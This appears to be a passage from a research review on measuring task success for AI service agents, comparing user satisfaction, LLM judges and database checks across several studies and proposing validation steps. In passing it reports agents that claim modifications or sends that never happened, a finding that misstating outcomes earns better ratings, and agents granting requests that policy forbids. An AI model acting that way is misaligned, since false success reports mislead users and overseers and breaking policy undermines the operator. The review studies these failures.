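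With only 40 conversations in this group, a standard calculation that treats the transcripts as independent shows that the true failure rate for conversations like these could be from 42% to 71%, and that the gap between satisfactory and other conversations could be up to about 18 points in either direction. The correlation between satisfaction and success is firmer evidence because it uses all 150 ratings. It was −0.147, with a range from about −0.30 to 0.01 by the same kind of calculation. This makes a useful positive relationship unlikely in this sample, but it is not evidence that satisfaction predicts failure, since the range just includes zero.

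With any one of the three raters left out, the 57.5% figure stayed between 56.4% and 60.5%. The other four ratings' correlations with success ranged from −0.168 to 0.085, but they add little independent support because raters who scored a conversation higher on one of the five ratings tended to score it higher on the others.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to know how many t-shirt options the shop has and to change all his pending t-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck polyester shirt. The agent verifies his identity, lists the options and reports that both modifications are complete. He leaves satisfied, and the panel rated the conversation 5.5. But the agent made only 12 of the 13 correct tool calls, and one pending order was never changed.

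### The supervisor and the shopper

The researchers also had language models judge the conversations under two sets of instructions. The first told the judge to act as an operations supervisor deciding whether the agent was safe to release. This judge received the task and the full record, including tool calls, and scored policy compliance first and then whether the agent resolved the task. The second told the judge to act as an ordinary online shopper and rate how the conversation had felt. This second judge received neither the task nor the tool calls. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles. The counts for its scores on the small sample are consistent with the panel's 150 transcripts.

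| Who approved | Conversations | Failure rate among approved | Failure rate among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Shopper | apparently the same 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervisor | apparently the same 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Shopper | 25-agent set | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Supervisor | 25-agent set | 20.0% | 40.2% |

In the 25-agent set, conversations the supervisor approved were half as likely to have failed. If one successful and one failed conversation are drawn at random, the supervisor scores the successful one higher about 73% of the time (counting ties as half), while the shopper does so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

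The shopper gave two agents, Qwen3-32B at the higher temperature and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost the same average score (5.60 and 5.62), but the supervisor gave them 2.54 and 5.20. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 37% of its conversations and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 78%.

The supervisor's 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% are not directly comparable because they come from different conversations with different base rates. On what appears to be the panel's own sample, the failure rate was only about ten points lower with the supervisor's approval. The supervisor also gave Yusuf Rossi's conversation 7 out of 7, although the tool calls it was shown included no change to one of his orders.

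Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it receives and not on how capable the model is. Their design can't quite establish this, because the supervisor had more evidence than the shopper but also answered a different question. A judge that read only the messages and assessed whether the task was resolved might have done better than the shopper, and a judge that had the full record and rated how the customer felt might have done worse than the supervisor. They tested neither combination.

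A second Amazon team found a similar contrast in *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They had language models write 566 conversations, some of which end with a contented user and an undetected error, such as an unsent email that the agent reports as sent. A judge that looks for signs of satisfaction caught at most 2% of these errors. A reward model, trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them, caught 70%, though it did slightly worse than the satisfaction judge on the easier cases. The satisfaction judge's low score was almost guaranteed, since these conversations were written to look satisfactory. The reward model's result is more informative because it shows that a transcript with its tool calls often contains enough information to reveal the error.

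### The right order and the wrong choice

The supervisor's average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Bodhwani and colleagues call this ranking validity and distinguish it from construct validity. The distinction matters because a company may use one score both to choose between agents and to decide whether any is good enough. If a judge rated every agent two points too high, its ranking would be correct, but a company relying on its scores would still approve agents that mostly fail.

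Even for ranking, 0.94 is less reassuring than it looks. Twenty-five agents form 300 pairs, two of which tied on success. The researchers asked how often the supervisor preferred the agent with the lower success rate:

| Difference in success rate | Pairs | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 211 | 0.9% |
| Less than 10 points | 87 | 31% |

The agents' success rates range from 28% to 87%, so most pairs are easy to rank. Almost any competent judge would put Claude Opus 4.6 above Mistral-Small, and ranking such pairs correctly is enough for a high overall correlation. Close pairs are harder to rank. At the lower temperature, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 77% of conversations and Opus 4.6 in 84%, but the supervisor gave GPT-5.4 the higher score, 5.62 against 5.03. When a team rewrites one paragraph of its agent's instructions, the old and new versions will usually be at least as close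 as these two agents.

Some of the 31% may come from sampling error in the success rates. For the strongest agents, these rates have standard errors of about 3 points, so if one agent is truly 5 points better than another, the measured order will be wrong about one time in eight. Even a perfect judge would then appear to make mistakes. The researchers reply that errors in the reference order should show up as disagreements with every judge. At least one of their five scores got 60 close pairs wrong, but all five were wrong on only four of those pairs. Elsewhere in the appendices, though, they explain that averaging four judges left the error at 31% because the judges tend to reverse the same pairs. Both observations can hold to a degree, but they support opposite conclusions about how often the judges make the same mistakes. The 31% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11.6% to 50.0%.

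GAUGE found that the most effective remedy was to let the judge abstain. When the judge abstained on pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise, the error on the remaining close pairs fell to 14.8%, but between half and two thirds of the close pairs then had no verdict.

A judge's provider can also affect the scores. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as supervisor, Anthropic's agents gained 0.75 points relative to other providers' agents. This barely changed the ranking, but it could easily lift an agent above a fixed pass mark.

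### Readers and customers

The three panel members hadn't bought anything from the shop and didn't need anything from it. They were also instructed in writing to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. People who follow these instructions will set aside some of what they notice about the outcome. The ratings therefore can't show that satisfied customers are unable to tell whether they got what they came for.

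The agent that had to stop after six steps never completed a task, yet the panel gave it an average of 4.64, higher than 10 of the other 11 settings. The researchers present this as their clearest example of satisfaction without success. The transcripts read as polite and helpful until they break off. But a real customer would notice that the chat had ended before the agent changed the order, and would probably not rate it so highly.

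The study by Zhou and colleagues partly answers this objection, because its participants played the customers themselves. Their reports of success had little relation to whether the script counted the conversation as a success, and their ratings of efficiency, overall quality and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same either way. So the pattern is not confined to people reading someone else's conversation. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the script misses much of what people value in a service, while Bodhwani and colleagues concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to success, and the lack of a relationship is consistent with both conclusions.

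Bodhwani and colleagues answer this with tutoring conversations in which the raters did have a stake. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid adults to choose a maths problem, work through it with one of nine language models as tutor, submit an answer and rate the tutor out of 10. Of 31 conversations rated 8 or higher, 12 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer. In one, the problem was how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. It then congratulated the student, who rated it 10 out of 10.

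*GAUGE* compares the 38.7% with its 20% ceiling, but the base rate matters too. Dou and colleagues' figures for the nine tutors imply that about 34% of all 427 conversations ended in a wrong answer. If the 50 conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues used were typical, students who loved their tutor were wrong about as often as students overall. This is weak evidence because it rests on only 31 conversations, but it agrees with the panel's ratings and comes from people who wanted the right answer.

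All these people gave their ratings before a mistake could come to light, as it would for Yusuf Rossi when the wrong shirt arrived.

### Simulated customers and the database check

The tasks and customers are synthetic, and Bodhwani and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether their results carry over to live service. They did repeat part of the study with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, on 216 retail conversations from the 12 settings:

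| Simulated customer | All failed | Shopper approved, failed | Supervisor approved, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 52.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 69.8% | 66.7% |

GAUGE reads the table as confirmation because every approved group failed far more than 20% of the time with either simulated customer. Compared with the base rates, though, satisfaction was a modest sign of success in these retail conversations. Conversations that the customer liked failed 15 percentage points less often than average with one simulated customer and 9 points less often with the other.

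The simulated temperaments probably weakened the relationship between satisfaction and task success, because they added variation in satisfaction that had little to do with the outcome. The shopper's average satisfaction score ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 depending on the customer's temperament. Agents did equally well with anxious and haggling customers, yet the shopper's scores for the two differed by 1.2 points. Real customers have moods too, but here the researchers set the mix of temperaments.

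The study also treats the database check as correct, although Kirgis and colleagues found airline tasks in the original τ-bench with errors or ambiguities that distort the result. Bodhwani and colleagues reply that the airline check involves no language model, and that the model used in the retail check changed only 4.5% of results. This shows that the check is consistent, but they do not claim that it agrees with people. However, random errors in the check would not explain the low correlation between its results and the panel's ratings. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts disputed 18.5% of the automatic verdicts across four families of benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Random errors at that rate would reduce a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.3, which is still well above what the panel's ratings produced. Errors that mainly affect satisfied customers, such as rejecting a solution that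 the customer was happy to accept, could reduce the correlation much more.

### One agent or many

The four crippled settings failed almost every time, and their average rating was 3.35, compared with 4.17 for the other eight. That difference should have produced a positive correlation between satisfaction and success. The overall correlation was slightly negative, so if the 150 transcripts resemble the set they came from, the panel must have tended to prefer the working agents' failed conversations to their successful ones.

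Refusals may explain this. In many airline tasks the correct outcome is to deny the customer's request, so an agent that breaks policy and grants it fails the task but pleases the customer. The shopper's scores fit this explanation, since 62.1% of the airline conversations it rated favorably had failed, compared with 24.1% of the retail ones, though airline tasks may also have failed more often overall. If refusals are the main cause, many of the "satisfied but failed" customers were right to think they had got what they wanted, even though company policy didn't allow it. Analyzing the tasks that call for a refusal separately would test this explanation.

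Agents with higher average satisfaction also tend to have higher success rates. Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction as carrying "essentially no information about task success", but their table of all 25 agents supports this only for individual conversations. Ranking the agents by the shopper's average score gives a correlation of about 0.84 with their success rates, as high as GPT-5.5 achieved as supervisor with the full record. Weak models tend to be both unpleasant to deal with and unsuccessful, so averages over a hundred or more conversations can separate them from strong ones even when a single conversation's rating is almost useless for judging success. Similar differences in quality between agents may help explain why some other studies, covered in the next section, find that satisfaction rises with success.

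## Studies in which satisfaction rises with task success

Bodhwani and colleagues found almost no relationship between satisfaction and success in single conversations, but a strong one between agents' average satisfaction and average success. Most of the high correlations in other studies also come from averages. The studies also differ in who gave the ratings and how much the raters knew about the outcome.

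### Averages for whole systems

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings from people in the United States who used one of seven voice assistants. Each participant talked to one assistant for up to ten minutes and then rated the conversation from 1 to 6. In 284 of the conversations, the assistant had to carry out a task in a simulated environment, such as booking a flight or sending a message, and software tracked how many of the required steps it completed.

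| Assistant | Steps completed | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 67.7% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini audio | 55.7% | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 |

Gan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between progress and satisfaction. They don't state the unit of analysis, but it must be the assistant rather than the conversation, because the seven pairs of averages in the table give the same correlation. With only seven points, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.33 to 0.98.

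Three of the 21 possible pairs of assistants are in opposite orders on the two measures. In the most striking case, GPT-4o-mini audio completed 50% more steps than Qwen3-Omni but had a lower average rating. The 0.21 difference in ratings is well within chance, so users may have liked the two equally, but they clearly gave GPT-4o-mini audio little credit for its extra progress. A possible reason is its inconsistent voice or language, which users mentioned in 30.9% of complaints about it, compared with 6.8% of complaints overall.

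These participants knew far more about the outcome than most users do, because a panel on the screen showed them in real time which steps the assistant had completed. They also earned an extra dollar for finishing the task, which may have raised some ratings directly.

Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, compared nine systems that recommend films. Real users held 467 conversations with them and said afterwards whether they felt satisfied or frustrated. A conversation counted as successful if a language model determined from the user's messages that the user had accepted a recommendation.

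Bernard and Balog ranked the nine systems by satisfaction and by several other measures, and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation. The correlation is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Success rate had a correlation of 0.67 with satisfaction. Reward per dialogue length, which is the number of accepted recommendations divided by the number of turns, had a correlation of 0.78.

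Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a correlation of 0.78 means the two rankings agree on 32 pairs and disagree on four. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.67 means they agree on 30 and disagree on six. The advantage of counting turns therefore comes from two pairs of systems, which is weak evidence that users mind long conversations. By the same calculation, the seven voice assistants have a Kendall correlation of 0.71, so the results of the two studies are closer than the correlations of 0.87 and 0.67 suggest.

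Bernard and Balog also tested Recall@1, a standard measure of whether a system's first suggestion matches the film in a recorded conversation. Its correlation with satisfaction was only 0.07 across the eight systems with published scores. The recording usually contains only one acceptable film, though a live user would accept many.

Users of a film recommender know whether a suggestion appeals to them, but not yet whether they will enjoy the film. Success and satisfaction also overlap in this study because both come from the same person's opinion of the suggestions. Even so, CRB-CRS, a system that retrieves prewritten replies, ranked fourth on reward per dialogue length but seventh on satisfaction. Some users said it made relevant recommendations but was slow and stubborn and misunderstood them.

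The relationship was much weaker when the conversations came from simulated users. The ranking by reward per dialogue length correlated with real users' satisfaction at 0.37 when a language model played the user and at 0.14 when an agenda-based simulator did.

### How averaging strengthens a correlation

An invented example shows how averages can correlate strongly when single conversations barely do. Four hotel-booking agents each serve 100 customers, who say afterwards whether they are satisfied:

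| Agent | Successful bookings | Satisfied after a success | Satisfied after a failure | Satisfied in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 |

For each agent, success makes no difference to satisfaction. Agent A, for example, satisfies 30% of the customers who get their booking and 30% of those who don't. Yet across the four agents, success rate and satisfaction rate have a correlation of 0.94. Across the 400 individual conversations, the correlation between success and satisfaction is 0.04. Of the 170 satisfied customers, 42.9% have no booking, compared with 45% of all customers.

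As in *GAUGE*, the better agents may simply be both more pleasant and more often successful. A single customer's satisfaction depends mostly on other things, such as her mood or how long she waited, and the effects of these largely cancel out in an average over 100 people.

If task success pleases each customer a little but moods vary a lot, the effect will be hard to see in single ratings and easy to see in averages. The averages can look the same if success has no effect on satisfaction, but the agents that succeed more often also please customers for other reasons. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare successful and failed conversations with the same agent.

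The standard errors that Gan and colleagues report for the voice assistants suggest that, between conversations with the same assistant, progress typically varied by about 38 percentage points and satisfaction by about 1.5 points. If progress and satisfaction had been unrelated within every assistant, the assistants' averages would still have had a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation across the 284 conversations would have been about 0.13. The actual correlation across conversations is probably higher, because participants could see their progress and wanted the dollar.

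Averaging can also change the answer to what users care about. Participants rated how effectively the assistant had helped them and how natural it sounded, along with their overall satisfaction:

| Correlation with satisfaction | Across 776 conversations | Across seven assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Naturalness | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Gan and colleagues base their conclusions on individual conversations, which suggest that being effective matters more than sounding natural. A developer might conclude from the averages that sounding natural matters at least as much.

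The appropriate unit depends on the decision. In the invented example, a company that chose an agent by satisfaction alone would rightly prefer C or D to A. But it could not use satisfaction to find the customers who have no room. Satisfaction also would not be a useful reward in training, because training rewards single conversations, and satisfied customers were hardly more likely than others to have a booking.

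### Single conversations

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers only one system, so differences between systems cannot have produced its result. The system, TWIZ-v2, guided users of Amazon's Alexa devices through recipes and home-improvement tasks. About 30,000 conversations over 12 months met the researchers' criteria, and in about 5,000 of them users chose to rate the system from 1 to 5.

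The researchers compared these ratings with 39 features of the conversations. The strongest correlation was 0.26, with how far the user had progressed through the task. Starting a task and completing one each had a correlation of 0.24. Longer greetings and wordier users were associated with slightly lower ratings.

The relationship looks stronger in the group averages. Users who never started a task gave an average rating of 3.05, those who started one 3.84, and those who completed one 4.17. Both sets of figures can be true because ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so users who had progressed equally far often gave very different ratings.

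Progress is also only a rough measure of success. A task counted as complete when the conversation reached the last step, and the researchers did not know how the cake turned out, though the user may have. Satisfaction could also lead to progress, since people who like a recipe and the assistant's manner are more likely to continue. Many users may only have been browsing, in which case stopping early was not a failure.

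Ferreira and colleagues also asked three annotators to read 100 of the conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own. Agreement among readers, including the panel in *GAUGE*, is therefore weak evidence that they have judged the users' feelings correctly.

The annotators must have disagreed with users about which conversations were good, because stricter standards alone would not change the order of the conversations. The researchers attribute the difference to strictness, since the annotators' average was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But 3.4 is the average over all rated conversations. The sample contained 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average in it was 3.0, and the annotators were only about 0.3 points stricter.

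Earlier research relied heavily on such readers. Sun and colleagues (2021) added satisfaction labels to existing dialogues, which makes it possible to study satisfaction without holding new conversations. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, asked which qualities of a reply or dialogue go with a good overall impression. They took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and had five crowd workers read each one. The workers treated the recommender as the system and rated several qualities as well as their overall impression:

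| Quality | Correlation with overall impression |
|---|---|
| Arouses interest in an unfamiliar film | 0.83 |
| Completes the task (the user accepts a suggestion) | 0.83 |
| Understands the user's request | 0.79 |
| Makes a suitable suggestion within three exchanges | 0.57 |
| Gives relevant replies | 0.56 |
| Gives interesting replies | 0.36 |

Siro and colleagues emphasise that arousing interest had the highest correlation with overall impression, but its lead over task completion was less than 0.01. In their regressions, relevance and task completion, which reflect whether the recommender did its job, together accounted for 76% of the variance in overall impression. Adding the other four qualities raised this to 84%.

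These correlations are calculated over single conversations, yet they are as high as the correlations between averages in the other studies. This is probably because, as with Walker's email form, one person supplied both numbers within a few minutes. Task completion was also the worker's opinion, although the transcript usually contained good evidence of whether the user had accepted a film. The 0.83 is therefore a correlation between satisfaction and perceived success, which usually correlates more strongly with satisfaction than a check of the outcome does.

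### Before and after learning the outcome

A customer who rates a booking at the end of a chat may not yet know whether it was made. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how such ratings change once the outcome is known. It tested nine language models as agents that operate a web browser. Another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, simulated users with 44 different profiles, such as a retired person on a small budget, and each user phrased the request in their own way.

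About half of the 74 tasks required an action, such as ordering food or sending a job offer, on a copy of a real website. When the agent delivered its result, the simulated user saw the agent's final message and the open browser tabs, and rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. The simulated user then learned what had changed on the website and rated its satisfaction again.

Average satisfaction with failed tasks fell from 3.55 at delivery to 2.39 after this verification. The simulated users believed that 56% of failed tasks were complete at delivery, and 27% after verification. Ratings of successful tasks changed much less. In randomly drawn pairs of one successful and one failed task, the successful task had the higher rating 62% of the time at delivery and 76% after verification (counting ties as half).

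Users based some of their first ratings on false information. Excluding requested stops, failed tasks received an average rating of 3.47 at delivery when the agent's message misrepresented the outcome and 3.13 when it was accurate. An agent could therefore earn a better rating by falsely claiming success, at least until the user checked.

Part of the fall, however, comes from agents that did exactly as the user asked. Some users wanted only a draft, or wanted to review the details before the agent sent anything. The automatic check, written for the original task, marks such a stop as a failure. *PersonaCUABench* separates these stops within a set of 343 action tasks on which the agent scored lower than it had with the original wording:

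| Outcome | Conversations | Satisfaction at delivery | Satisfaction after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped where the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 |
| Other failures | 205 | 3.25 | 2.42 |

The simulated users whose agents had obeyed them were the most satisfied at first and the least satisfied once they were told that the website had not changed. The simulation caused this reversal. The language model playing the user also had the original instruction, which was to send the offer or place the order, and it apparently rated the agent against that instruction even though it had asked for something else in the conversation. A real customer who had asked to see a draft would not be shocked to learn that the agent had sent nothing.

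The simulated users' ratings were inconsistent even before verification. One user, the retired person, wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent a job offer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped without sending it, and the user rated one agent 5 and the other 2.

Across the 343 tasks, verification lowered satisfaction by an average of 1.23 points. Requested stops make up 40% of these tasks but account for about 60% of the total fall. Without them, the average fall is 0.83 points. They also inflate the rise from 62% to 76%, because the second rating and the automatic check both count a requested stop as a failure. *PersonaCUABench* therefore treats the rating at delivery as the better measure of whether the agent served the user.

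Two people also rated a sample of the conversations, and their agreement with the simulated users was weak. Their ratings exactly matched the simulated users' in about 37% of cases at delivery, and in 32% and 36% after verification. The experiment makes it plausible that learning of a failure lowers real customers' satisfaction, but it cannot show by how much.

### How much of the disagreement this explains

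Averaging probably explains most of the gap between the highest correlations and those near zero. The best evidence is the shopper judge in *GAUGE*, whose scores did not predict success in single conversations but correlated with it at about 0.84 when averaged by agent. Both calculations used the same judge and conversations and differed only in the unit of analysis. The correlations of 0.87 for voice assistants and 0.67 and 0.78 for film recommenders were also calculated across systems, so they are consistent with a weak relationship within each system.

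Knowledge of the outcome matters less on the evidence so far. If the ratings in *PersonaCUABench* were roughly normally distributed, the change from 62% to 76% would correspond to a rise in correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.4 for single conversations, and the requested stops account for some of that rise. The correlation was 0.26 for users of the Alexa assistant, who at least knew which step they had reached, and −0.15 for the *GAUGE* panel, who read transcripts and did not know the outcome. A rise of 0.2 or less could explain part of that gap, but it could not turn a correlation near zero into one of 0.87.

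No study here randomly chose which real users were told the outcome of their own task, so the effect of knowing the outcome on satisfaction remains uncertain. For the participants who could watch the voice assistants' progress, there was no comparison group that could not see it.

Refusals are another difference that neither explanation covers, and they may have weakened the relationship between satisfaction and task success in *GAUGE*. Someone following a recipe wants the same result as the assistant guiding her, so progress should please her. An airline customer, however, may want a refund that the assistant is supposed to refuse. If the assistant grants it, the task has failed, but the customer will be pleased, and checking her reservation afterwards will not change that.

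## How to test whether a success metric is valid

When a success score correlates poorly with user satisfaction, the correlation alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Both may be right if they measure different things. Measurement theorists divide the question of validity into narrower questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Separate kinds of evidence

Psychologists faced this problem early because they cannot observe a personality trait directly and compare it with a test score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out construct validity in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) identifies two requirements as the core of their account: measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should not (discriminant validity).

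A metric can meet the first requirement and fail the second. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) mentions measures of social intelligence that correlate highly with measures of mental alertness, so a high score might only mean that someone is alert. The same paper gives little weight to face validity, which is whether a measure looks right. Researchers can use face validity to reject a measure but not to accept one.

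Samuel Messick's account of validity also covers the consequences of using a score. Braggaar and colleagues note that researchers have applied his six aspects of validity (content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential) to tests of machine reading. Under the consequential aspect, a formula can be acceptable for one use but harmful for another, for example acceptable for comparing finished systems but harmful for training them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, lists consequential validity separately from predictive validity. A score could predict users' behaviour well today and stop doing so once developers reward systems for raising it.

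Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain why some errors matter more than others. When someone measures a person repeatedly with a ruler, small errors in both directions cancel out in the average. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. An average of more profiles would be more precise but still too high. Likewise, running more test conversations averages out chance differences in a simulated customer's wording, but not a flaw in the scoring rule.

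Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what the construct is, and they regard the second kind as disputes about values. An airline and a passenger who wants a refund that the airline's policy forbids disagree about what success is, and no correlation can settle whose definition the metric should use.

### How often researchers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark designers collect such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then removed unsuitable papers and coded the remaining 445. For each benchmark, they recorded what its designers claimed it measured, its tasks, its scoring method and the evidence for those claims.

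| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% includes papers that only argued that their design better captured what users want, so the share that ran a test that could have produced evidence against their own benchmark is probably lower. The figures are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

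In dialogue research, the same name can refer to very different measurements. Braggaar and colleagues found 108 constructs in their 122 studies and grouped 14 of them under task success, including effectiveness, errors and customer loyalty. These 14 constructs appear in 43 papers, and the review's table has 48 entries that pair them with methods of measurement. "Success" alone has 13 entries, drawn from only 13 papers. One entry is Recall@k, which checks whether the right reply is among a system's top k choices, and another is a think-aloud protocol, in which users describe what they are doing as they do it.

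The review warns that authors use one name for different constructs and different names for the same construct. Its own entry for Inform groups two papers as measuring whether the system gave the correct entity, but the inform F1 in one of them measures whether the system supplied the details the user requested, as the section on ConvLab explained. Authors also use the same measure under different construct names. One paper used success and Inform rates to measure the "suitability" of a system's replies, and the expected number of turns per session appears under both success and intention to use.

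Braggaar and colleagues conclude that hardly any papers provide evidence that their metrics are valid.

### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below use these ideas to test a success metric. They require complete records of the conversations, including tool calls and the final state of the database.

1. State the construct. "The traveller has a reservation for a suitable hotel on the right nights, and correct answers to her questions" is specific enough to test, while "the system is good at bookings" isn't. The statement should also settle whose view counts when the customer and the company want different things.
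2. Check that the goal covers the need. Ask people who have recently booked a hotel what would have made the booking useless, and compare their answers with the slots in the written goal. Then check that the scoring rule uses all of those slots.
3. Rescore the same conversations with a second implementation. A programmer who hasn't seen the original script writes another from the published description, and people read every conversation on which the two disagree.
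4. Run a trivial agent. Try one that does nothing, one that recites every detail in the database and one that refuses every request. If any of them scores well, the metric gives credit for something other than success. As an opposite check, score conversations in which competent people completed the task, nearly all of which should pass.
5. Degrade a working agent and see whether the score falls. Introduce one known fault at a time, so that the expected fall is clear. Suppose 80 of 100 conversations pass, and the testers make the agent book the wrong nights in 40 of those 80. A valid score should fall from 80% to 40%. MultiWOZ Success would stay at 80%.
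6. Compare the score with measures that should agree with it and measures that should not. An expert who reads the full record should usually reach the same verdict, and so should a traveller who answers a follow-up call after her stay. Longer replies or a different dialect should not change the score if the outcome is the same. The testers should calculate these correlations within a single system, because averages for several systems can agree for other reasons.
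7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 after developers have optimised systems on the score. The key figure is the share of passing conversations that really succeeded, before and after training. In the invented example of policies A and B in the section on training, 75 of A's 80 passes had the right nights (94%), but only 60 of B's 90 did (67%).

Bean and colleagues also recommend an error analysis, in which researchers read the failures and check whether a lack of the intended ability caused them. For example, if a ConvLab conversation fails because the simulated user can't recognise a correct phone number, that failure is evidence against the metric's validity.

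### Three metrics put to the test

The table applies steps 2 to 7 to MultiWOZ Success, match rate and τ-bench's database-state check. For all three, the claim in step 1 is that the system handled the user's request correctly if the conversation got a full score. "Untested" means that no study described in earlier sections gives a direct result.

| Test | MultiWOZ Success | Match rate | Database-state check |
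|---|---|---|---|
| The goal covers the need | Contradicted: the script ignores booking dates | Contradicted: it ignores requests and booking dates | Contradicted: 17 of 50 airline tasks had a faulty answer key or an ambiguous instruction |
| A second implementation agrees | Contradicted: the same human replies score 90.9% or 96.6% | Untested | Contradicted: a programming error rejected correct cancellations |
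| A trivial agent scores near zero | Untested | Untested | Contradicted: doing nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| The score falls when an agent gets worse | Untested | Untested | Supported: about 65% for working agents, 5% for crippled ones |
| It agrees with related measures | Untested | Untested | Contradicted: only a weak link to participants' reports of success |
| It ignores unrelated features | Contradicted: a table of every detail passes the request test | Untested | Contradicted: 67.0% or 75.9%, depending on the simulated customer |
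| It holds up after training | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The database check has the most contradictions of the three because researchers have tested it the most, so the count doesn't show that it is the worst. It also has the only supported cell. Match rate has just one contradiction, but it also has six gaps, so the low count is no reason to trust it. The comparison of 16 systems in the section on ConvLab came close to filling one of those gaps. Success nearly halved when the researchers changed only the component that writes the replies. But that success rule combines match rate with inform recall, and nobody had damaged the system on purpose, so the size of the expected fall was unknown.

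The contradictions also differ in seriousness. The problem behind the 38% figure has simple remedies (see the section on τ-bench), whereas the missing booking dates in MultiWOZ require a new rule. The weak link between the database check and participants' reports is the least damaging entry in its column, because the participants, rather than the check, may have been mistaken. Experts disputed 18.5% of the verdicts in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, which is a substantial error rate but far lower than the participants' reports alone would suggest.

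Similarly, changing the simulated customer may change how often the agent really succeeds. The script could then be right about every conversation, and the contradiction would apply only to using the success rate as a measure of the agent alone. A reported rate of 75.9% would also depend on how easy that particular customer was to serve.

The evidence for the one supported cell is weaker than it looks, because the agents in *GAUGE* were so severely impaired that almost any metric would detect the difference. The finding doesn't show that the database check would detect an agent that misstates the cancellation policy, because that error can leave the database in the correct state.

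The bottom row is empty, although developers already train systems on scores like these. Cheng and colleagues came closest to a result for MultiWOZ, but they measured the gain with a simulated user trained alongside the system. To fill that cell, reviewers would have to check, both before and after training, how many of the passing conversations had really succeeded.

### A language model as the judge

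Some researchers have replaced the script with a language model that reads the written goal and judges whether the system met it. Unlike a script, the model can accept any hotel that fits, doesn't need placeholders, and can interpret an answer however it is worded.

*MAC*, the 2025 paper on clarifying questions mentioned in the section on MultiWOZ, is an example. Its formula for success includes only constraints, but according to its description, the judge should also check requested details, such as a train's arrival time. The judge, GPT-4o, assesses whether the agent's final response meets every requirement in the goal. In the main experiment, GPT-4o also plays the agent and the user. Average success was 53.7% without clarifying questions and 58.4% with them, a gain of 4.7 points. The abstract gives a gain of 7.8 points, which comes from comparing the best of five runs for each version.

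The paper acknowledges that the judge may occasionally pass an incorrect conversation, but says its researchers did not observe this. It reports no comparison between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts. Errors that affected both versions equally would have little effect on the comparison between them, but clarifying questions might themselves mislead the judge. An agent that asks about every detail produces a transcript containing all the constraints, even if it then makes the wrong booking.

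Suppose the true success rate is 51.4% with or without clarifying questions, and the judge passes 95% of successful conversations in both cases. If it also passes 10% of the failures without clarification and 20% of the failures with it, the measured rates will be:

without clarification: 0.95 × 51.4% + 0.10 × 48.6% = 53.7%

with clarification: 0.95 × 51.4% + 0.20 × 48.6% = 58.5%

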